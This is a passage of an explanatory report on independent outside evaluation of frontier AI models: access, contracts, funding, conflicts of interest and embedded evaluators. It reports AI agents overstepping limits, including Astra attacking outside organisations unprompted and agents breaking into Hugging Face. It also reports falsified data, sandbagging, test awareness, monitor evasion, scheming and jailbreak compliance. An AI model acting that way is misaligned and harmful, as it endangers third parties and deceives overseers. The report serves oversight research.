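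The members spoke the languages, so they could check the quality of the standard test. Missionaries had translated the text used in that test, and most of the models had trained on text from the same source. Eleven volunteers corrected machine translations of other material, including a survey about COVID-19. The scores below use BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

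| Translation from English into | BLEU on religious text | BLEU on the COVID-19 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Fon | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Shona | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 |
| Hausa | 41.1 | 27.0 |

Scores on the religious text overstated translation quality in five of the seven languages, often by a lot. The survey scores compare each translation with a corrected version of itself, which usually raises the score, so the low scores are more convincing. The high Yoruba score is harder to interpret, because the model may have done well or the volunteer may have changed too little. Only Hausa had two people checking the survey.

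*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) came out of the same community. It combines 22 datasets that cover 15 kinds of task and 64 African languages. Coverage is uneven, since 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five datasets. Some questions are translated from English, and Adan and colleagues warn that a low score on such questions may come from the translation rather than the model.

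Other parts test abilities that a translated English benchmark would miss. Ojo and colleagues created a dataset by removing the tone marks and accents from sentences in Yoruba, Igbo, Wolof, Fon and Ghomálá', then asked models to restore them, a task with almost no equivalent in English. Another dataset contains African tweets, including one in Yoruba that calls Igbo people brainless. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro first classified this tweet as ordinary abuse, but after seeing five labelled examples, it recognised the tweet as hate speech against an ethnic group.

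Models with similar English scores also differed widely in African languages. On seven tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 85 in English and Google's open model Gemma 2 27B averaged 81. In 14 African languages, the averages were 66 and 44. Both models date from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but anyone who compared them only by their English scores would have badly underestimated the gap in African languages.

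### What a contribution is worth without control

These results are good evidence that people can do valuable work on infrastructure they don't control. AfroBench used OpenAI's credits and still reported that OpenAI's model did poorly in African languages. Adan and colleagues describe no case of a company withdrawing support because it disliked a finding. The alternative to a limited role may also be no role at all. The network's first exercise reported results for Swahili and Yoruba with no documented African participation in the analysis.

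Central control also has some advantages. In the 2025 exercise, 13 fraud tasks contained hidden instructions. The human markers passed the larger model on all 13 in Kiswahili, 4 in English, 3 in Japanese and 1 in Mandarin. The model is unlikely to have been so much safer in Kiswahili. Differences in translation or marking probably explain most of the gap, so stricter common rules would have helped. Other participants could write some of those rules instead of Singapore. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead the work on one type of harm, including its scoring, and the others could then follow that participant's rules.

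Users may benefit less from the Kenyan results than they should, because the report calls the two models only "Model A" and "Model B". A Kenyan bank or hospital can't use it to choose a safer product. The network wanted to improve testing methods, not compare models, which is reasonable for a first attempt at testing agents. But someone has to repeat the tests on named models before most users can act on the results.

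Control matters most when outsiders want to repeat a test, publish the results separately or continue testing when new models come out. Adan and colleagues' argument is strongest on these points. None of the company programmes they examined offers long-term access that renews automatically, so researchers have to apply again. The published terms don't specify what researchers may publish. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but the public record shows no dedicated computers and no right to reuse the full set of tasks.

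Money for a single round of tests is probably not the main obstacle. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 on each commercial model for a benchmark with well over 300,000 test items, and 156 agent tasks should cost much less. Adan and colleagues also recommend that participants get direct access to models, written terms that last several years, and permission to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped build. That permission would cost the leading institutes very little and would let Kenya test the next model without waiting for another joint exercise.

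## Testing by invited organisations before release

Kenya's institute had no documented right to rerun the tests it helped to write. When a developer invites organisations to test an unreleased model, those organisations design and run their own tests, but they also depend on someone else for access. The developer decides which version of the model they receive, for how many days and with which safeguards.

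### From invitation to publication

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and receives access to an early checkpoint. The developer may also share some of its own results so the evaluator knows where the model has improved. After the tests, the evaluator writes up its findings, the developer reviews the text, and a summary usually appears in the system card. Some evaluators also publish a full report, as METR and Irregular did for GPT-5.

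OpenAI uses outsiders in three ways. In an independent evaluation, a team applies its own methods to an open question, such as whether the model deceives people. In a methodology review, outsiders examine OpenAI's tests instead of running their own. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and rate its help in a survey, as the biologists did for GPT-5.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's staff retrained the model to see whether an attacker could bring it to "High" capability in biology or hacking, a level that calls for extra safeguards. If they retrained it badly, they would underestimate the danger, and OpenAI could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. Outside reviewers assessed the methodology, and their recommendations led OpenAI to change the final retraining procedure. But the reviewers worked from OpenAI's records, so they were more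 likely to notice a weak method than a missing or mistaken record.

### What the contracts allow

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 let evaluators use their findings for non-commercial research and publication, but evaluators must not disclose confidential information and must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The definition of confidential information is very broad, covering OpenAI's unreleased models, those models' outputs, any work the evaluator produces by using them, and the terms of the contract.

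A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it when the evaluator wants to publish, and the definition includes "versions and snapshots". Read literally, the clause keeps results from an early checkpoint confidential even after the final version launches, unless OpenAI agrees to publication.

Another excerpt is less restrictive. It lifts confidentiality from the results of research on the public version of a model, so an evaluator could repeat its tests after launch and publish the results. It also ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, but not those covering trade secrets. However, the two excerpts use different names for the parties and may come from different contracts, so some evaluators may not have these rights.

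An evaluator whose report OpenAI refused to approve probably couldn't say so, because the findings and the contract are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often OpenAI refuses. Apollo's terms for its embedded work in 2026 are better in this respect too. Mowshowitz quotes a provision that lets Apollo explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions.

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside testers with money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but testers may still want to be invited again.

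### What different kinds of access reveal

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can prove that the model sometimes does something harmful, but proving that it never does is much harder. If 300 test prompts produce no harmful answer, a failure rate of 1% is still plausible, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). This calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test.

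A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). Its answers could be identical in both cases, but its visible reasoning may reveal the sandbagging. This evidence is weaker if the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI measured this control by giving models rules to follow in their reasoning. Astra followed them in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%.

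Evaluators sometimes also receive a "helpful-only" model, which answers harmful requests as well as harmless ones. If a normal model does badly on a test of biological weapons knowledge, it may be refusing to answer, and a jailbreak could get past the refusals. Testing the helpful-only version gives a better estimate of the model's knowledge. Evaluators can then test the normal version to see how well its safeguards protect that knowledge. OpenAI provides helpful-only models when it judges that a test needs them.

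The deepest access is to the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers set by training. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send questions and read answers miss too much. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model to reveal abilities it normally refuses to use, and examine its internal activity for signs of problems that don't appear in its text.

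*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats question-and-answer access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that this access provides direct evidence about the system, works with any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice, which is no longer safe to assume because some models can recognise a test and may behave better during it. Apollo Research (2026) gives this as a reason outside evaluators need access to models' internals.

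Developers object that deeper access could expose their most valuable secrets. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes secrets that are valuable mainly in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as the idea behind an algorithm. A developer can let evaluators study training data on the company's own computers and limit how much they can copy out. But software can't stop evaluators from remembering a few sentences about an algorithm, which can be just as valuable, so developers have to rely on non-disclosure agreements to protect them.

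Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators also need to keep their held-out test questions secret from the developer, and call for arrangements that protect both sides.

Testing a model with its safeguards off can also endanger other people. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that the institute tests hacking ability with some safety filters disabled and the internet open, to measure what a model can really do. Its technical paper on what went wrong in July 2026, quoted by Willison, reports 19 cases in 122 runs of two hacking challenges where agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

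### Four organisations test GPT-6 Astra

At least four outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026.

| Evaluator | Time | Access | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks | Four business days | Early checkpoint, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards | A record score on one virology test, but no gain on some others | Narrower tests than planned |
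| Apollo Research | Three days | Near-final checkpoint, with visible reasoning on two days | Much less falsified data than with GPT-5.6 Sol | The model often mentioned being tested |
| AISI | "Limited" | Included the model's reasoning | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations | Unfinished tests of whether the model can evade monitoring |
| Irregular | Not stated | Tests without public internet | 86 of 226 hacking challenges solved, against Sol's 34 | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |

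SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for testing, but SecureBio received four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators have to rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Apollo looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. In one research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Apollo still did not consider these low rates substantial evidence that Astra was well aligned. At the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 50.6% of samples.

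Even if Astra behaved badly only in the half of runs where it didn't mention a test, its rate in those runs would still be only about 0.34%. The bigger worry is that Astra may recognise a test without writing that it has. Another AISI result makes this more plausible. Without any written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems at a level that AISI equated to 30.9 minutes of human work, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although contamination may have inflated Astra's figure.

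Apollo also couldn't check whether Astra recognised tests more often than Sol did, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. It compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. At the same effort, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. Without the figure for Sol, it is hard to tell how much of Astra's better behaviour came from noticing the test.

AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges, with other language models simulating the outside world. Astra sometimes attacked organisations outside the challenge without being asked. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often discussed the task's limits in its reasoning before going beyond them, so at least some of the attacks were not simple oversights. In separate tests, AISI found no case where Astra sabotaged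 safety research unprompted.

Astra's reasoning also often mentioned the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much less alarming. But AISI notes that models from other companies have taken unauthorised action after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated. AISI began further experiments on this question and, on 28 September, published its own account of the attacks.

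These tests had a limited effect on the release. Based partly on Irregular's results, OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" level for hacking, which brought stricter safeguards. OpenAI's own tests supported the same rating, so it might well have reached that decision without Irregular. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. OpenAI had found similar results in its own tests and still released the model, arguing that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions.

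A government institute can also compare models from different companies because several developers give it access. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI had already seen strong results from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and took GPT-5.5's result as a sign that progress in hacking wasn't confined to one company's models.

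### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. The models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release. Each company used the other's API and relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the tests could run.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's side. Versions of Claude Opus 4 served as auditor and judge, the same two roles as in Petri, and the judge usually didn't know which model it was scoring. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's best models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as advice on planning a terrorist attack, when their instructions encouraged them to comply, and a direct request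 was usually enough. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was good at following an operator's rules when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions that tested whether models make things up, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time and was often wrong when it did answer. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made things up more often.

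Both companies rightly warned against exact comparisons. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which people had found weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Claude did well on it, but nobody had searched as persistently for Claude's weaknesses. Anthropic ran its own models without extended reasoning, whereas OpenAI usually tested Claude with reasoning turned on. Anthropic also could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Some of Claude's apparent jailbreak failures were mistakes by OpenAI's automatic grader.

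A competitor acting as an outside tester has the staff, computers and unpublished tests that many nonprofits lack, and it doesn't depend on the tested company for income. But it sells rival products, so it can gain from finding faults in the other company's models and from choosing tests that its own models pass. In a joint exercise, each side also has a reason to be lenient, because the other is about to publish a report on it. The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

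The published findings are more credible where they go against the tester's interest, as when Anthropic reported that a rival's model often did better than its own. OpenAI, however, used its report to promote GPT-5, which it had released in the meantime, as an improvement on several of the faults.

Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and OpenAI suggested ways to make future rounds easier. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* says that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. A year later, the four organisations that tested Astra were two nonprofits, a security company and a government institute, with no rival developer among them.

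### What a test of the finished model misses

The tests of Astra took place shortly before its release, but a model can do harm much earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal hacking exercise, so a test just before release would have come too late. The break-in is the strongest evidence for Apollo's argument, made in September, that outsiders should also examine how developers use their models internally.

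Apollo's July essay makes a separate argument about training. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. Apollo argues that such a model could pass a final test if it avoided obvious misbehaviour while the developer could still catch it, and if its reasoning were too obscure for anyone to work out what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might not meet both conditions, so evaluators could notice the problem there.

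Developers can make the final test less informative without meaning to. When they see bad behaviour during training, they change the training to remove it, but sometimes they may only teach the model to stop showing it. Suppose that a developer repairs ten separate faults, and each repair has a 90% chance of removing the fault and a 10% chance of merely hiding it. The chance that at least one fault remains hidden is

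$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

The finished model passes the developer's tests either way. An outsider who knew about the ten repairs would know where to look.

Apollo proposes that outsiders get access in stages. They could start by testing intermediate checkpoints themselves, or supply tests for the developer to run. Later they could inspect training data, perhaps only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently, or data from an old training run where secrecy matters less. They could also review a log of what the developer noticed during training and what it did in response. Outsiders could do much of this work during training, so it need not delay a release.

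Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has seen a model scheme in this sustained way outside an experiment, so evaluators don't know exactly what to look for. That is a good reason to start with small trials, since outsiders can't develop reliable methods without seeing some real training runs.

Testing also has to continue after release. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing again when a developer makes a major change to the system, such as adding web search, or when outside research gives users new ways to draw abilities out of a model.

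OpenAI agreed to a trial of Apollo's approach in November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff will be able to examine training data, intermediate checkpoints and records of some training processes, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI.

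## What makes an outside evaluator independent

The limits that OpenAI set on Apollo's trial would bind any evaluator, however honest and skilled. Adan and colleagues therefore treat independence as a property of the whole testing arrangement, not of the evaluator alone. That arrangement has several parts, and an evaluator can be independent in one and dependent in another:

- Choice of method. A developer that picks the tests can leave out the ones its model would fail.
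- Sufficient access. An evaluator who sees a model only with its safeguards on may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.
- Control of the text. A developer with the final edit can cut a finding or bury it in qualifications.
- Secure funding. An evaluator that needs the developer's next contract to pay its staff has a reason to be mild.
- No other business ties. A firm that also sells the developer consulting services could lose that income over a harsh report.
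- Protection from retaliation. A developer can sue an evaluator, or refuse it access to the next model.

In its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist about the evaluator's ties to the developer. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters, according to the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

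In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked for conflicts of interest that the standard would miss. The last column below lists them.

| What AEF-1 covers | Failure it should prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's control over the evaluator's organisation or finances | A developer's dependant approves its model | Control by a competitor, although the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shares |
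| Disclosure of potential conflicts of interest | Readers trust people who stand to gain from the result | Donors' investments in AI companies |
| Staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation | People judge their own employer | Jobs they have just left, past consulting and job offers |
| Shares held by an evaluator's spouse or dependants | An evaluator's household profits from a good result | Shares held by a brother, sister or parent |

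AEF-1 also covers testing time, but it is voluntary and could not get SecureBio more than four days with GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the gaps in the table have already mattered. One of the people who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so METR could accurately answer "No". METR disclosed the discussions anyway, and Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from its disclosures. OpenAI chose the company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still owns the shares or has any control.

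AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers a job offer, but a specific question, which other fields already ask, would be harder to overlook. The scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing product discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

### The Forum's five conditions

On 18 September 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter with five conditions for such work. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

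- Independence. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. This is meant to stop evaluators from protecting their income. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Accenture would fail this condition if it also earned large sums from other work for Anthropic.
- Different viewpoints. Developers should embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Otherwise a developer could pick one evaluator that shares its blind spots.
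- Transparency. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, with only limited redactions, and speak directly to the company's board. This stops executives from filtering bad news.
- Protection from retaliation. Evaluators should be safe from vengeful lawsuits and confident of their funding after an unflattering report, so that they don't censor themselves.
- Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. A developer could otherwise show evaluators only its best evidence.

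Many of the signatories work for evaluation organisations, which would gain access and influence under these conditions. The conditions are still reasonable, because each addresses a way a developer could make a weak test look strong.

The condition on retaliation protects evaluators but does not mention the developer's staff, who often know best where to look. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, embedded evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the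 dismissals.

### Who could reward a favourable finding

Suppose that an evaluator finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, there is a probability $q$ that it loses future work worth $V$. If it hides the fault, there is a probability $p$ that someone discovers this, which would cost it $L$ in lost business and reputation. Hiding the fault is profitable if

$$qV > pL.$$

If reporting a fault gives an evaluator a 30% chance of losing \$2 million in work, the expected cost is \$600,000. Hiding it costs less on average, \$250,000, if the evaluator has a 5% chance of losing \$5 million as a result. Most evaluators don't reason this coldly, but the same pressure can influence smaller choices, such as whether to call a result "concerning" or "notable". Each way of paying for evaluations changes who controls the chance of losing work, $q$, and the value of that work, $V$.

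| Who pays | Who could reward a favourable finding | Possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Another contract and access to the next model |
| Donors | Donors with money in AI companies | Another grant |
| A pooled fund | Whoever governs the fund | More assignments |
| Government | Officials who want good relations with AI companies | A larger budget or another contract |

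When the developer pays, it controls both the evaluator's pay and its access to the model. Even if payment does not depend on the result, as OpenAI promises, the evaluator may still hope to be hired again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused a top rating.

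There is also a good argument for making developers pay for outside evaluations, because they create the risks and profit from the products. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports fair pay for evaluators, partly to help the field become an established industry.

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but it does use free tokens from AI companies, both to test their models and for its own research and engineering. OpenAI likewise covers Transluce's computing costs. Donors could cover these costs instead, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model, so even an evaluator that refuses a developer's money could still lose that access.

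METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations, such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and by many individuals. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. As stated, the rule doesn't cover people who only own shares in those companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities behind many evaluators. He documents connections but no case of a donor changing a finding. Donors who fear AI may prefer alarming results, so philanthropic money could bias a report toward either alarm or reassurance. METR's sensible test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

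With a pooled fund, developers don't pay their evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would help start it. No single developer could then reward an evaluator with another contract, but the developers together might still influence the fund.

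Kalkar and colleagues want to prevent this by keeping both companies and evaluators out of the fund's management. The law would require companies to pay fees based on how much evaluation their products needed. A separate authority would decide which evaluators were qualified. Those evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan that described the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. The fund would compare prices only among bids that met its technical and security requirements, and could rotate work among the evaluators who submitted them. A developer could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but could not choose a replacement.

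The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more faults. Evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. The American body that oversees company auditors already runs on compulsory fees from listed companies. The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is a weaker model because it started with \$130 million but relies on Meta for more. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for one institution that would both accredit and fund evaluators. A single institution would be simpler, but an evaluator that fell out with it might have nowhere to find work.

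If the government pays, developers lose financial influence, but ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may not welcome a damaging report. Kalkar and colleagues add that government bodies can suffer from political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps. Public money also doesn't guarantee access, since AISI depends on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. METR combines private donations with support from AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office.

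### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state required private auditors to measure the plants' pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

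Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit.

For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. In the formula above, random assignment and central payment reduced $q$, and the repeat checks raised $p$.

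Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Emissions from plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mainly because of cuts at the worst polluters. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how well random assignment would work without repeat checks.

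Central payment would be the easiest of these changes to copy in AI, since it requires only a fund and a rule that makes developers contribute. Random assignment is harder because few organisations can test a model for deception or for help with biological weapons, whereas many auditors in Gujarat could take the same measurements. A fund might have only two or three qualified candidates in each field, some with conflicts of interest. Rotating evaluators is a partial substitute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends rotation because evaluators who keep returning to the same developer can become too familiar with it. However, each new evaluator needs time to learn the developer's systems.

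Repeat checks could work even better for AI models than for factories, because a saved checkpoint stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team could run the same test with the same harness, as long as the developer kept the checkpoint available. Judgements, such as whether a company supervises its agents well enough, would be much harder to check. Even honest measurements can differ widely, as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol did.

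The biggest difference between Gujarat's pollution audits and AI evaluation is what happens after a bad result. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish a plant for exceeding it, so owners had a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. Most AI tests have no agreed limit, and the developer usually decides what to do about a poor score. Changing how evaluators are paid might therefore make reports more honest without making models safer. There is also no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results on the scale that Gujarat's auditors did. They are more likely to accept a narrow question or soften a conclusion, and repeating the measurements would not reveal either.

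### Small evaluators and large developers

Rotation and repeat checks both require more evaluators than exist today. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. That October it announced about \$17 million in philanthropic support for a project on dangerous capabilities in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it reported commitments of around \$71 million from the previous six months. OpenAI's March 2025 funding round was worth up to \$40 billion, more than 560 times as much.

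METR's website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff. Six METR employees now have access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If METR sent six people to each of the four companies in its 2026 risk assessment (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), it would need 24 people, almost as many as its listed technical staff. That would leave little time for research or investigating accidents.

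More money may not solve this quickly. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field's problem is partly money, because evaluators need a viable business model. Both can be right, since METR's success with donors doesn't help smaller groups pay their staff.

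### People who change sides

Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of experts. Barnes worked at OpenAI until 2022. She told TIME that she left partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations, and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Former employees know how the company works and do not necessarily favour it.

Readers should still know about such connections. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, among others. Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Cunningham may have been fair, but former employees can own shares, and they may go easy on old colleagues or be too hard on them. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors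 connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*.

Future jobs with the developer are a bigger risk than past ones, because the developer can offer them during the evaluation. An evaluator could require staff to report job talks with the developer immediately and leave the project. It could also bar them from joining a company for some months after assessing it. With these rules, a small organisation may lose the only person who understands a particular test, and some experts will refuse to work under such limits.

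Disclosure rules also don't cover shared opinions. According to research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, many evaluators and developers' staff know one another and think about AI risks in similar ways, which could create a "monoculture". People in such a group can be honest and still all overlook the same danger.

### Which risks deserve the evaluators' time

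Several American states have begun to create or study independent verification organisations, which would be licensed to evaluate AI. Kalkar and colleagues argue that most of these plans focus on leading developers and catastrophes, and neglect the employers, schools and hospitals that use AI every day. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or \$1 billion in damage from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The bill would not cover a program that unfairly rejected a million job applicants.

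One proposal is to evaluate particular uses of a model instead of the model in general. The same model might write emails and screen job applicants, but perhaps only the screening would need an outside evaluator. For an AI tutor in schools, the evaluator would need to understand education as well as AI. It would also need the developer's records of how the underlying model works and the tutoring company's records of what happened when children used it. Schools, teachers and parents would all receive findings they could use. Organisations that buy AI tools rarely have the developer's information, so they can't easily run such evaluations themselves.

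The people making this argument have an interest in it. Two of them organise a project on testing AI in real-world use, and some work at Humane Intelligence, which carries out evaluations. The focus on catastrophe also does not come only from developers. METR chose to study loss of control because it believes this could happen too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious. Some outside evaluators do examine everyday harms. Transluce, for example, has published a report on how models behave in conversations about mental health.

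There is a good case for starting with the most severe risks while evaluators are scarce. A school can stop using a bad AI tutor and a company can reconsider a rejected applicant, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Severe risks may also arise inside the developer before a model is released, when outsiders need special access to look for them. Kalkar and colleagues include severity and reversibility among their criteria for deciding which systems need independent evaluation.

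This argument is a weaker reason to delay work on everyday uses. Testing an AI school tutor requires teachers, experts on children and classroom records, and would take little time from specialists in deception or virology. The two kinds of evaluation compete mainly for money and political attention. A pooled fund could pay for both, but only if its rules did not limit independent evaluation to testing frontier models for catastrophic risk.

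## Outside evaluators working inside the labs

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, where they can see how it uses its models before release. METR did this for the first time at Anthropic in March 2026. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had arrangements with six organisations, on very unequal terms.

### What outsiders can learn on site

Developers use their own models as agents that write code, run experiments and test other models. The danger from such an agent depends on its tasks, its permissions, and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. Testing a model through an API reveals very little about any of these.

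One example is monitoring software, which developers use to watch their agents and flag suspicious actions. To judge it, an evaluator has to find out whether it covers the agents that matter, whether it catches harmful behaviour reliably, and whether staff act on the flags. The developer could build a copy of the system for outsiders to test remotely, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched the real system, which engineers keep changing.

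Training records can show how a model came to behave well. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo its records of training interventions, so Apollo will know which fixes to check for hidden faults.

Lab staff can explain records that would otherwise mislead an outsider. During the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first was too limited. Remote evaluators can ask such questions too, but sensitive answers take longer to get.

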